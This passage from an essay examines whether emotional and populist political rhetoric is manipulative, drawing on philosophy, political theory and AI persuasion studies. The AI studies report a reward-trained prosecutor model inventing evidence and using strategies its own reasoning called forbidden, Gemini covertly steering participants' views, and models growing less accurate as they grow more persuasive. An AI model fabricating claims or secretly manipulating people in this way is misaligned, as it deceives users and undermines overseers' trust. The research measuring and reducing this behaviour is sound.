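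Jason Stanley's *How Propaganda Works* (2015) gives a more specific reason for suspicion. Its main target is speech that presents itself as serving an ideal while tending to erode it. Such speech can be true. Stanley imagines a non-Muslim American politician announcing that there are Muslims among us, which is accurate but works as a warning and invites listeners to treat some of their fellow citizens as a threat. Stanley doesn't condemn all emotional rhetoric, since he thinks some of it helps a society live up to its ideals. Applying his test therefore requires judging which ideals are at stake and how the speech is likely to affect them, and political opponents will often disagree about both.

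The defence of emotion is much older. Aristotle begins the *Rhetoric* by complaining about teachers who show speakers how to stir up a jury and neglect the case itself. He compares stirring up a jury to warping a ruler before using it. But he then treats emotion as one of the three means of persuasion, along with argument and the speaker's character, and analyses what each emotion responds to. He describes fear as distress at the prospect of serious harm that seems close, so a speaker who shows that the harm is remote gives the audience grounds to stop being afraid. Aristotle also observes that fear makes people deliberate as long as they have some hope of escape, which the flood leaflet provides in its last sentence.

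Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are themselves judgments about what matters to a person's life. Someone who fears a flood is judging that something important is in danger. That judgment can be mistaken, but it can also be a mistake not to feel fear. A resident on the flood plain who reads "1 in 50" and feels nothing may not have understood the number, in which case a purely statistical leaflet would have left her worse informed than the leaflet about the stairs. But Nussbaum is wary of fear in particular, and in *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018) she describes how easily it turns into blame and damages democratic life.

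In *Civil Passions* (2008), Sharon Krause draws on David Hume to argue that people can't make decisions without caring about something, so a debate without feeling could never reach a conclusion. For her, an impartial citizen sympathizes with everyone affected. That standard supports the picture of the sleeping children, but the leaflet falls short of it by not encouraging sympathy for the pensioner on the hill who would struggle to pay the tax.

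Bryan Garsten's *Saving Persuasion* (2006) is about power more than psychology. Garsten argues that Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant distrusted orators so much that they tried to have contested questions settled from a single authoritative public standpoint instead of by the judgment of ordinary citizens. He prefers a politics in which leaders have to persuade, because a persuader must start from people's existing opinions and feelings and leave them to judge. He admits that this invites both manipulation and pandering. But a standard of acceptable speech also gives power to whoever sets it, and that person may never have to persuade anyone.

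Together these writers make a strong case that emotion in a message is not a fault in itself, but they don't show that any particular appeal is fair. On Aristotle's and Nussbaum's views, as on the trickery account, we still have to judge whether the feeling suits the facts.

### Who gets to sound reasonable?

Some political theorists object to making calm, impersonal argument the norm because of whom it favours. Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that the style treated as neutral in public debate belongs to institutions such as universities, courts and legislatures, and to the educated, mostly white and male people who have run them. Other people can find this style intimidating, and when they speak with anger or hurt, listeners may take the emotion as a sign that they have no argument. Young later called this internal exclusion, in which a person is allowed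 to take part but others don't take her seriously. She wanted public debate to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument, and she pointed out that a dispassionate tone is also a rhetorical choice.

Lynn Sanders reached a harsher conclusion in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She cited studies of American juries in which men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more and were more likely to become foreperson. She thought teaching everyone to argue well would not solve this, because prejudice also affects whose arguments people listen to. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience in their own way. The jury studies support her view of who dominates a discussion, but they are weaker evidence about emotion, because a quiet juror whom the others ignore may be calm.

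Defenders of deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions should rest on public reasoning among equals, have answered in different ways. Seyla Benhabib replied in 1996 that stories and greetings belong in everyday political life, but that laws need reasons which people who don't share the story can examine. John Dryzek, in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), accepted any form of speech that doesn't coerce and that connects a particular experience to something more general. He applied the same conditions to argument, which can also be used to bully people. At the town's meeting about the wall, a tenant could shout about her ruined flat and still meet Dryzek's conditions by adding that the rest of her street is just as exposed.

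In an early vote in 1993, the US Senate supported renewing a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag, by 52 to 48. Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black senator, responded with a furious speech and threatened to hold up the Senate's business. The Senate then reversed itself by 75 to 25. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson discuss the case in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) and accept that impassioned speech can be justified when it forces others to consider an issue they had been overlooking. A rule against heated language would have counted against the speech that made the senators reconsider. Critics could also have called the speech manipulative on one of the accounts above, because the threat to delay business was a form of pressure.

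The exclusion argument is more convincing against rules about tone than as a general defence of emotional rhetoric. Rich campaigns can buy the most moving advertisements, and demagogues often direct anger at the minorities Young wanted to protect. Young accepted that rhetoric can manipulate and thought the remedy was criticism.

Calling speech manipulative can also exclude people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire criticized *Phishing for Phools*, a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, because they inferred manipulation from choices they considered irrational. The same mistake is easy to make about voters who respond to a style that educated people dislike.

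### What can a judge tell from the text alone?

If every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, someone can condemn an emotional style just by reading the message, but the anti-smoking poster is then manipulation too. Under the other accounts, they would need facts beyond the message.

| Account | What the text may show | What else a judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reflection | Vivid images, missing arguments | How much deliberation the setting calls for, and what else the listener has heard |
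| Hidden influence | Very little | Who sent the message, how they chose its targets, and what the listener understood |
| Trickery | The claims made and the feeling aroused | Whether the claims are true, whether the feeling suits the facts and, on some versions, what the speaker believed |
| Pressure | An explicit threat | How hard it was for the listener to refuse |
| Carelessness | Very little | Why the speaker chose this method |

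The text of a message can sometimes be strong evidence of manipulation. Anyone can read a threat to publish names. Viewers can also recognize a bad inference without knowing the campaign's private thoughts, as when the 2018 advertisement drew a conclusion about a whole group of asylum seekers from one murderer. In both examples, though, the evidence is what the message threatens or implies, and a calm message could contain the same threat or inference.

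Susser and colleagues acknowledge that their account of manipulation is demanding. They count an attempt as manipulation only if it succeeded, so an investigator has to establish both what the manipulator intended and what the target came to believe or do. They suggest looking instead for manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. This removes the need to prove success. But the signs they look for are hidden influence, exploitation of a weakness and targeting of particular people, and an investigator would find most of these in a campaign's records rather than its prose.

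Barnhill doubts that settling the definition matters much in practice. When people call a message manipulative, she suggests finding out which feature bothers them and whether that feature is a problem in the circumstances. Does the message contain a false claim? Does it mislead without saying anything false? Does it arouse an inappropriate emotion, and inappropriate according to whom? She adds that even a justified charge of manipulation doesn't establish that anyone should stop the message from circulating.

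Her approach splits one vague accusation against the flood campaign into several that people can debate separately. Anyone can check the engineers' report to see whether the leaflet exaggerates the risk tenfold. Whether the accurate leaflet frightens people too much is a matter of judgment, and families beside the river may disagree with the pensioner on the hill.

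## How do other AI researchers draw the line, and does it track harm?

Barnhill's questions suit a reader judging a single leaflet. A company that wants to know how often its model manipulates people has to check thousands of replies, so it needs a fixed list of what to look for. Two groups of AI researchers published such lists in 2026. Both used a model judge to count the kinds of persuasion they considered unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether appeals to fear and guilt were acceptable.

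### Eight cues and 42 strategies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They treat eight "manipulative cues" as signs of it: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, doubt about one's environment, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They chose these cues from a longer DeepMind taxonomy after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

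*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and Princeton University, sorts 42 strategies into 31 aligned and 11 misaligned ones. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, rumours and false promises. The other seven are coercive and include threats, social punishment, impersonating an authority and "belief coercion" (dictating what the listener should conclude).

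The study's appendix gives the full list and classifies all emotional appeals as aligned. "Negative emotion appeal", defined as using emotions such as guilt, fear or anger to persuade someone, has the same status as citing statistics. So do time pressure, scarcity and priming. Priming relies on small cues that often work unconsciously, which is about as close as ordinary persuasion comes to literally bypassing reason.

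Wei and colleagues write that earlier taxonomies, including DeepMind's, "largely overlap". The two lists do overlap on false promises, but not on fear and guilt. Neither team designed its list for political speech. The 42 strategies are adapted from research on persuading chatbots to break their safety rules, and the DeepMind team used its cues to study conversations about investments and food supplements as well as politics.

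### Campaign lines under both lists

The table applies the published definitions, read literally, to invented campaign lines. The lines are set in the town voting on a flood wall, where the engineers put the yearly flood risk at 1 in 50.

| Campaign line | The eight cues | The 42 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| "Each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that the water comes over the wall." | No cue | Aligned (evidence) |
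| "Each year there is a 1 in 5 chance that the water comes over the wall." | Appeal to fear | Misaligned (misrepresentation) |
| "Picture brown water coming up your stairs, with your children asleep." | Appeal to fear, but only if it exaggerates the danger | Aligned (negative emotion) |
| "Stay home on Tuesday and you let your neighbours down." | Appeal to guilt | Aligned (negative emotion) |
| "The insiders who run this county look after their own." | Othering and maligning | Aligned, unless it passes off a rumour as fact |
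| "The local paper printed the wrong flood figures." (It did.) | Doubt about one's environment | Aligned (evidence) |
| "The polls close at eight, so go now." | False urgency | Aligned (time pressure) |
| "Vote yes on the new wall." | No cue | Misaligned (belief coercion) |

The two lists agree on the first two lines, where the only difference is whether the number is right. They disagree on most of the others.

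Some of these verdicts are absurd. DeepMind's definition of false urgency covers pressing someone to act by "emphasising a limited timeframe", even when the deadline is real, so it includes every reminder to vote. Belief coercion includes asserting what decision the listener ought to reach, which might be a fault in a prosecutor addressing a jury but is the purpose of a campaign leaflet.

The definitions also treat true statements inconsistently. An appeal to fear counts as a cue only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the accurate leaflet doesn't count. The definitions of guilt and of doubt about one's environment have no such condition, so a true statement that a newspaper made a mistake counts as a cue. A sensible judge, human or machine, would probably let that statement pass, but only by using its own idea of fair criticism instead of the definition.

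Neither list includes populist framing. The closest entry is DeepMind's "othering," which means dividing people into an in-group and an out-group and attributing bad qualities to the out-group. Wei and colleagues list no similar misaligned strategy, and they count building a sense of community with words like "we" and "us" as aligned. A candidate who used the line about insiders would therefore fail El and Zou's populism test and DeepMind's list, but could pass Wei and colleagues' list if she had evidence.

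### Harm in the method and harm in the result

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done to a person by trying to get around her judgment, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her. A guilt trip that leaves a voter unmoved causes process harm but no outcome harm.

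To study both, the team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. About 3,600 took part in the experiments on public policy. Each person rated their support, from 0 to 100, on one national issue, such as police use of facial recognition, British tax breaks for private schools or cash payments to Indian farmers. A third then read six cards arguing for one side. The rest discussed the issue with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while the model secretly tried to move them towards one side.

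The two chat groups differed only in the model's instructions. For one group, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative cues. For the other, they gave it the same secret goal, didn't mention the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Participants rated their support again afterwards. They could also sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign group the researchers had made up.

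With the instruction, 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 percent without it. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues. But the additional cues made little difference to what people thought or did.

| Public policy experiments | Model told to use cues | Model not told to use cues | Cards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
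| Initial opponents who changed sides | about 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both chat groups changed sides and signed petitions significantly more often than the group that read cards. The two chat groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Participants also barely noticed the cues. They rated the two versions equally helpful, and rated the manipulative one only 0.2 points less balanced on a five-point scale.

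The researchers also looked at individual conversations. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. None of the cues was significantly linked to petitions or donations. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't control when the model used each cue. It may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. The comparison between the two chat groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

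The results outside politics were less reassuring. In the health experiments, 55 percent of those who first preferred the other supplement changed their minds when the model was told to use cues, compared with 41 percent when it was not. In the finance experiments, the instruction led more people to increase an investment they already favoured. The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear which cues were responsible.

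Akbulut and colleagues conclude that cues don't cleanly predict changes of mind and that developers should measure both. This suggests that a company can't reliably estimate how dangerous a model is by counting cues before release. That weakens the practical case for penalising fear and guilt in political conversations, but not the moral case, because process harm doesn't depend on whether the persuasion succeeds.

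Neither of the researchers' measurements captures harm directly. The outcome figures count anyone who moved towards the model's side, but someone who changes her mind about high-speed rail has not necessarily been harmed, and may have learned something. The researchers call this measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason, and research ethics would have stopped them from doing participants serious harm. The process figure concerns the method, but the researchers assume that the eight cues it counts are manipulative, which is the point in dispute. A philosopher who thinks guilt is sometimes a good reason to vote could accept all the numbers and still deny that the extra appeals to guilt wronged anybody.

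### How well can a model judge recognise the cues?

The figures of 30.3 and 8.8 percent also depend on the judge. To check the judge, Akbulut and colleagues first assembled clear examples with and without each cue, labelled by two to five outside experts. The judge was right 94.8 percent of the time.

They then built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out the obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply using the written definitions. The judge matched their labels only 57.3 percent of the time, and they found no cue in about three in ten of the replies it flagged. The researchers attribute the drop to edge cases, where the cues "are to some extent subject to interpretation".

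Finally, experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and -0.046 between the experts and the laypeople, which is no better than guessing. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that the experts agreed more with the judge than with the laypeople, but 0.15 is still very low.

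Political speech probably contains many hard cases. Many candidates say that their opponents don't care about people like you, which is harder to judge than the rare claim that opponents are vermin. A judge that is reliable only on the clear cases will look accurate in a test made of them but do much worse on an actual campaign.

Wei and colleagues report better agreement. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the judge's verdicts on the 11 misaligned strategies in 30 conversations and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts. Since they saw the verdicts first, they may have been inclined to accept them. The task was also easier, because every conversation came with a complete list of the facts the speaker was allowed to use.

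### Training a model to win over a jury

That list of facts came from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Wei and colleagues used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed set of evidence. Two versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its estimate of the probability of guilt after each of three speeches. The researchers then trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's reported estimate.

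Training made the prosecutor far more convincing. When a stubborn juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10 percent, the smaller model raised that estimate by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training, and the larger one by 86, up from 37. The prosecutor also lied much more, fabricating more than six claims per trial after 100 rounds of training, compared with about one before. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, it invented a surveillance video from the pub.

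The model also invented more facts when selling houses and giving nutritional advice, settings it had not trained on. Like El and Zou's candidates, it was rewarded for whatever worked, and nobody had asked it to invent facts.

The experiment made lying unusually effective, though. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might present only part of the evidence, but that whatever he did present "is always true". A juror told this has no reason to question a surveillance video, even in a trial held before the First World War. Voters are much more suspicious of candidates. The study is good evidence that a model will learn to fabricate when fabrication is rewarded, but not of how often it would be rewarded in an election.

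The researchers then tried to prevent the problem. Telling the model which strategies were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. In some cases, the model's written reasoning identified a strategy as prohibited, but the model used it anyway. Training the model to recognise fabricated claims made it nearly perfect at spotting them but hardly changed how many misaligned strategies it used.

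A direct penalty worked better. When the researchers listed the rules and also lowered the reward for each misaligned strategy the judge found, the number of these strategies fell by more than half. If the model had first been trained on clean examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the drop was 72 percent for the smaller model and 61 percent for the larger one. Training still made the model more persuasive, but by much less than when it was free to use misaligned strategies.

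Most of that improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies, and the distortive ones proved harder to remove. A model can drop a phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" more easily than it can stop inventing evidence, especially since training had also made it worse at recognising its own inventions. A company that penalised a political model on the judge's overall score might therefore get one that sounded more respectful but still made things up.

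Wei and colleagues found that even the judge could not reliably spot invented evidence when simply asked to, so they had it extract the prosecutor's factual claims and compare them with the numbered evidence for the trial. An election has no such list of facts, so someone would have to look up the claims and argue over the sources.

### Persuasion in a reasonable tone

The largest experiments on political persuasion by AI suggest that the greater danger may be in calm, factual-sounding text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They randomly assigned each model a persuasion method. Some methods were emotional or personal, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the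 persuader listens sympathetically and shares experiences. Another was to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible.

Models that used facts moved opinion the most, by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models that the researchers had simply told to be persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, which suggests that the number of claims mattered more than any emotional technique.

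Many of the claims were wrong, however. The researchers had an AI with web search rate more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combinations of model and method produced about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate.

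The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more convincing. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain also notes that inaccuracy tended to rise along with persuasive power, but that nobody had shown inaccurate information to be more persuasive in itself. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones that support its case.

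A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the topics and prepare in advance. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage disappeared.

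This study also measured word choice, which is close to style. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer words that signal doubt than the human persuaders, but neither difference explained its advantage. Its listeners were poor at noticing when it was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

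A test of style can miss a harmful falsehood. Suppose a chatbot calmly tells a resident that a similar wall ran 40 percent over budget, that the river has stayed two metres below the top since 1990, and that insurers won't lower their premiums. If the river nearly came over the wall in 2014, the second claim is false and could do her serious harm. But it contains no fear, guilt, urgency or attack on an out-group, and none of the eight cues covers false reassurance. A judge using El and Zou's populism question wouldn't flag it either. A judge using the list by Wei and colleagues would mark it as false information, but only if the judge had the river records.

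A test that treated a large number of facts as suspicious would be no better. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a long list of claims can be a sign of a well-informed speaker, and someone has to check whether the claims are true.

Accuracy checks can also affect political parties unequally. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots try to win votes for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that work by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but that claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than claims for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A fact-checking system would therefore have flagged chatbots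 supporting right-leaning candidates more often, for errors that the models, not the candidates, had made.

### How much does it matter outside an experiment?

The participants in these studies had agreed to a long conversation about politics. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and most voters won't spend that long debating tax policy with a machine. The effects also shrink with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

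Suppose a chatbot secretly aimed to change a user's views on an economic policy, argued against them whenever the topic came up, and moved her opinion only slightly. On the hidden-influence account, this chatbot would be manipulative, but one that argued openly would not be, even if it changed far more minds. Someone who cares mainly about outcome harm might worry more about the open chatbot, while someone who cares about process harm would object to the secret one even if it had little effect.

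Changes of opinion may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act. The lack of a link between DeepMind's cues and donations therefore doesn't show that emotional style is harmless in the last week of a campaign, when the aim is often to get supporters to vote. None of these experiments tested how years of hostile language affect people's trust in institutions or in each other.

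### Accurate text can still mislead

Checking only the facts would miss accurate text that leads people to the wrong conclusion. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls AI text "misaligned" when its presentation leads people to worse decisions than they would make if they used the same information rationally. Under this definition, whether a style is misaligned depends entirely on how readers respond to it.

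The researchers asked 162 people with medical training to answer questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis and then reconsider. The AI's analysis raised accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81 percent of cases. When the AI had chosen the right answer, participants still changed 5.6 percent of their initially correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 10.3 percent when it had not.

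In one of the switches to a wrong answer, a participant had correctly decided against treating a patient who had earwax but no complaints about his hearing. She changed her mind after the AI mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. This was possible, but the AI overemphasized it. A campaign could likewise overemphasize a rare crime or an unlikely vaccine side effect without saying anything false or using any of the 11 misaligned strategies.

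The experiment is weaker evidence about style than its title suggests. Participants compared their own first answer with an AI analysis that contained new information as well as new wording, so the information may have caused some of the mistakes. The researchers also ran a test that held the information constant and varied only the language, but it used language models as the decision-makers. A better study would give human readers the same facts in several styles.

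This definition would be much harder to apply to politics. The researchers could count harmful changes of mind because each exam question has one correct answer. To do the same for the flood wall, they would need to know how each resident should vote.

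## Is populist speech harmful to democracy?

Researchers can look for damage to things a democracy depends on, such as trust in institutions, turnout, accurate information and limits on government power, without knowing how anyone should vote. El and Zou's case against populist language rests partly on its effects on trust and polarization. Political scientists have studied both for years, but much of their research concerns populist parties and governments, and those findings may not apply to a sentence in a speech.

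### What counts as populism?

Most researchers now start from a definition by the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde. *Can thin populism be manipulated without manipulating host ideology?* (2025) quotes his 2004 version, in which populism divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's will. Mudde calls this a thin ideology because it implies no position on taxes or immigration. Populists take those positions from a thicker "host" ideology, such as socialism or nationalism. A classifier based on Mudde's definition would look for a virtuous people, a corrupt elite and a moral conflict between them. The hospital message about insiders who "forget the honest people who pay for it" has all three.

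Benjamin Moffitt sees populism as a style that politicians perform. As Van der Veen, Dzebo and colleagues (2024) summarise his view in *Classifying populist language in American presidential and governor speeches*, the style sets the people above the elite and often involves bad manners and a focus on crises. A classifier for this style would look for insults, slang and warnings of collapse, and would work better on video than on a transcript. It might not flag the hospital message, which is fairly polite.

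The Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau and the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe treat populism as a way of building a political majority. Tenants facing high rents, nurses on low pay and patients without an emergency room have separate complaints, but they can come to see themselves as one people if the same powerful group has ignored them all. Mouffe's *For a Left Populism* (2018) recommends this as a strategy. To detect this kind of populism, a classifier would have to track how a campaign connects such demands over many speeches, and in Mouffe's view a positive result would be no reason for concern. *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues, 2025) reports that followers of this approach, known as the Essex school, increasingly define populism by the opposition between people and elite, which brings them closer to Mudde.

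Jan-Werner Müller argues in *What Is Populism?* (2016) that critics of elites are populists only if they also claim that they alone represent the people. This claim implies that their rivals are illegitimate and that citizens who vote for those rivals don't fully belong to the people. A classifier built on Müller's account would flag "I speak for the real people of this county, and nobody else does," but not the hospital message.

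Müller's definition ties populism most closely to harm, because democracy depends on parties accepting that their opponents may win and govern. It therefore makes populism harmful partly by definition. A researcher who uses Müller's definition will more readily conclude that populists threaten democracy than a researcher who uses Mouffe's, even if both study the same politicians.

### Grading a speech from 0 to 2

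Holistic grading, the standard way to measure populism in speeches, follows Mudde's definition. Kirk Hawkins, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, adapted it so that trained coders read a whole speech and give it a single score. A 0 means little or no populism, a 1 means clear populism that is mild or inconsistent, and a 2 means strong populism throughout. Coders learn the scale from example speeches by Tony Blair (0), Barack Obama (0.3), the Canadian prime minister Stephen Harper (1.0), Sarah Palin (1.5) and the Bolivian president Evo Morales (2.0).

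Coders use a guide to judge whether the speaker presents politics as a battle of good against evil, treats the elite as a conspiracy, demands change to the whole system and suggests that any tactic is acceptable in the fight. Reading the whole speech helps because a single phrase can be misleading, but the method is slow and expensive. Coders must know the language and the country's politics well and need a lot of training.

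Jung and colleagues tested whether language models could replace human coders. They gave each model an adapted version of the coders' training course, including ten example speeches with the reasoning behind each score. The prompt was about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. El and Zou gave their judge one question and three sample phrases.

The models then graded 12 speeches by leaders of Britain, Turkey and Montenegro. The best two, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, both used extended reasoning and differed from the human scores by an average of about 0.15 points or less. GPT-5's agreement with the human graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.97, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout, one of the weaker models, reached 0.65. On the same measure, DeepMind's judge of manipulative cues reached only 0.15 with human experts on hard cases.

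The result is encouraging, but the test was small and mostly easy. The British and Montenegrin speeches nearly all scored close to zero, so most of the variation came from four Turkish speeches. The best models also tended to pull extreme scores towards the middle. Hawkins and his colleagues published their database of human scores in 2022, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

### The same speeches, twice as populist

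Van der Veen and colleagues took a cheaper approach. They fine-tuned a small language model on neutral sentences and on passages that human coders had identified as populist or pluralist (accepting that people legitimately disagree). The model labels every sentence in a speech, and the speech counts as populist if its share of populist sentences passes a cut-off fitted to the data.

The researchers trained one version on speeches by US governors and another on speeches by 2016 presidential candidates, then swapped the two.

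| Speeches being classified | Training examples from | Sentences labelled populist | Speeches classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates | Presidential candidates | 21.6% | 89% |
| Presidential candidates | Governors | 46.8% | 71% |
| Governors | Governors | 21.9% | 85% |
| Governors | Presidential candidates | 15.9% | 86% |

The share of sentences classified as populist more than doubled between the two tests, even though the candidates' speeches were the same. Van der Veen and colleagues think the presidential examples were more extreme. A classifier trained on the subtler rhetoric of governors flags milder sentences that one trained on blatant populism does not.

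A percentage of this kind therefore means little on its own. The rise El and Zou found is still informative because they used the same judge before and after training, but another judge might have put the starting point at 15 percent or at 50. A company that promised to keep populist content below a fixed level could meet the promise by changing the examples.

The classifier's largest errors involved combative speeches, including California governor Gavin Newsom's attack on his Republican challenger and Hillary Clinton's attack on Donald Trump. It sometimes mistook a partisan attack for populism, as El and Zou did with the line about the "radical progressive left". But it measured more than hostility, since it correctly classified another divisive speech by Clinton as not populist and recognised a populist speech by Louisiana governor Bobby Jindal with no divisive language.

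### Who talks this way?

American politicians of both parties have used populist language for decades. In *Trump and Sanders aren't blazing new trails*, Bonikowski and Gidron (2016) examined speeches that Democratic and Republican presidential candidates gave in the last two months of each campaign from 1952 to 1996. Democrats tended to attack economic elites, while most Republicans attacked politicians and bureaucrats. They cite Bill Clinton, who complained in 1992 that a "slick Washington operator" could get whatever he wanted while people who cleaned the streets got a tax increase.

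Candidates further from power tended to use more populist language. Sitting presidents and former vice presidents used the least, and candidates who held no elected office used the most. In 1952, when Dwight Eisenhower was a general running against the party in power, 42 percent of his speeches contained populist language. Four years later, when he was president, 11 percent did. Bill Clinton's share fell by 28 percentage points between his two campaigns. For this reason, Bonikowski and Gidron argue in their paper, *The Populist Style in American Politics*, that researchers should treat populism as a feature of particular claims rather than a fixed trait of politicians.

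Bonikowski, Luo and Stuhler (2022), in *Politics as Usual?*, studied presidential nominees' speeches up to 2020 and concluded that hostility to elites, low national pride and authoritarian themes had long been present in both parties. Trump differed from earlier nominees by combining them with open appeals to exclusionary nationalism, which others had only implied.

The parties are not always equally populist, though. *US governors populism database* (Dzebo, Jenne and colleagues, 2025) scored 400 speeches from 100 governors' terms and found more populism among Republicans than Democrats. But left-leaning campaigners also have reasons to use populism. The Nation (2026) reported on message tests in which independents and undecided voters liked "kitchen table" populism far better than attacks on Trump.

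According to Gennaro, Lecce and Morelli, a candidate's decision to use populist rhetoric is likely to depend on how many local voters are disillusioned, whether the candidate is an outsider and how close the race is. Outsiders can attack the elite more believably, so a rule against populist framing would restrict challengers more than incumbents, whichever party was in office. This would itself harm democracy, because elections are supposed to give people outside government a fair chance to criticise those in it.

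### Does populist language erode trust?

In early 2017, researchers ran the same online experiment in 15 countries, 14 of them in Europe. Participants read a short news item predicting that people's money would soon buy less. One version gave only the facts. Others presented ordinary citizens as victims, and some of these blamed politicians, immigrants or both.

In *The Effects of Populist Identity Framing on Populist Attitudes Across Europe*, Hameleers, Schmuck and colleagues (2021) used answers from 7,271 participants to test whether populist messages made people think in more populist terms. They measured hostility to elites, the belief that ordinary people are all alike, and the belief that the people should rule directly. Messages that stressed the importance of ordinary people strengthened all three. The increase in hostility to elites gives some support to the charge that populist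 speech harms democracy, since such hostility is close to distrust of politicians, but wanting the people to have more say is hardly a harm.

The effects on other opinions were small. Blaming politicians raised agreement with the item's message by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. Blaming immigrants lowered agreement by 0.12 points and made participants less willing to share the article, discuss it or sign a petition. The results were less consistent in individual countries.

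More worrying evidence comes from Ecuador, where Bessen (2024) found that populist framing can make voters more accepting of executive actions that weaken democratic institutions. This is closer to the harm critics have in mind than a general dislike of politicians is. But the study measured what people say they would accept, in a country with a long history of populist presidents. Researchers would need to replicate the finding elsewhere before treating it as a general effect.

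Testing a single message can't show what happens after years of exposure. *Expressing or Fuelling Discontent?* (Rooduijn, van der Brug and de Lange, 2016) followed the same Dutch voters from 2008 to 2013. Discontented people were more likely to support populist parties, but people who supported those parties also became more discontented. The second effect would not appear if populists only expressed existing distrust. The study could not separate the effect of the parties' style from that of their policies or everything else their supporters heard, so it is weaker evidence about populist speech than about populist parties.

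### Does it polarize people?

An experiment in Britain isolated populist language more carefully. In March 2022, 8,890 adults read about a fictional candidate and rated both the candidate and one of nine policy issues. They then read the candidate's argument for or against the policy and rated both again. Some participants saw a plain argument, while others saw the same position with added lines praising the British people and condemning out-of-touch elites.

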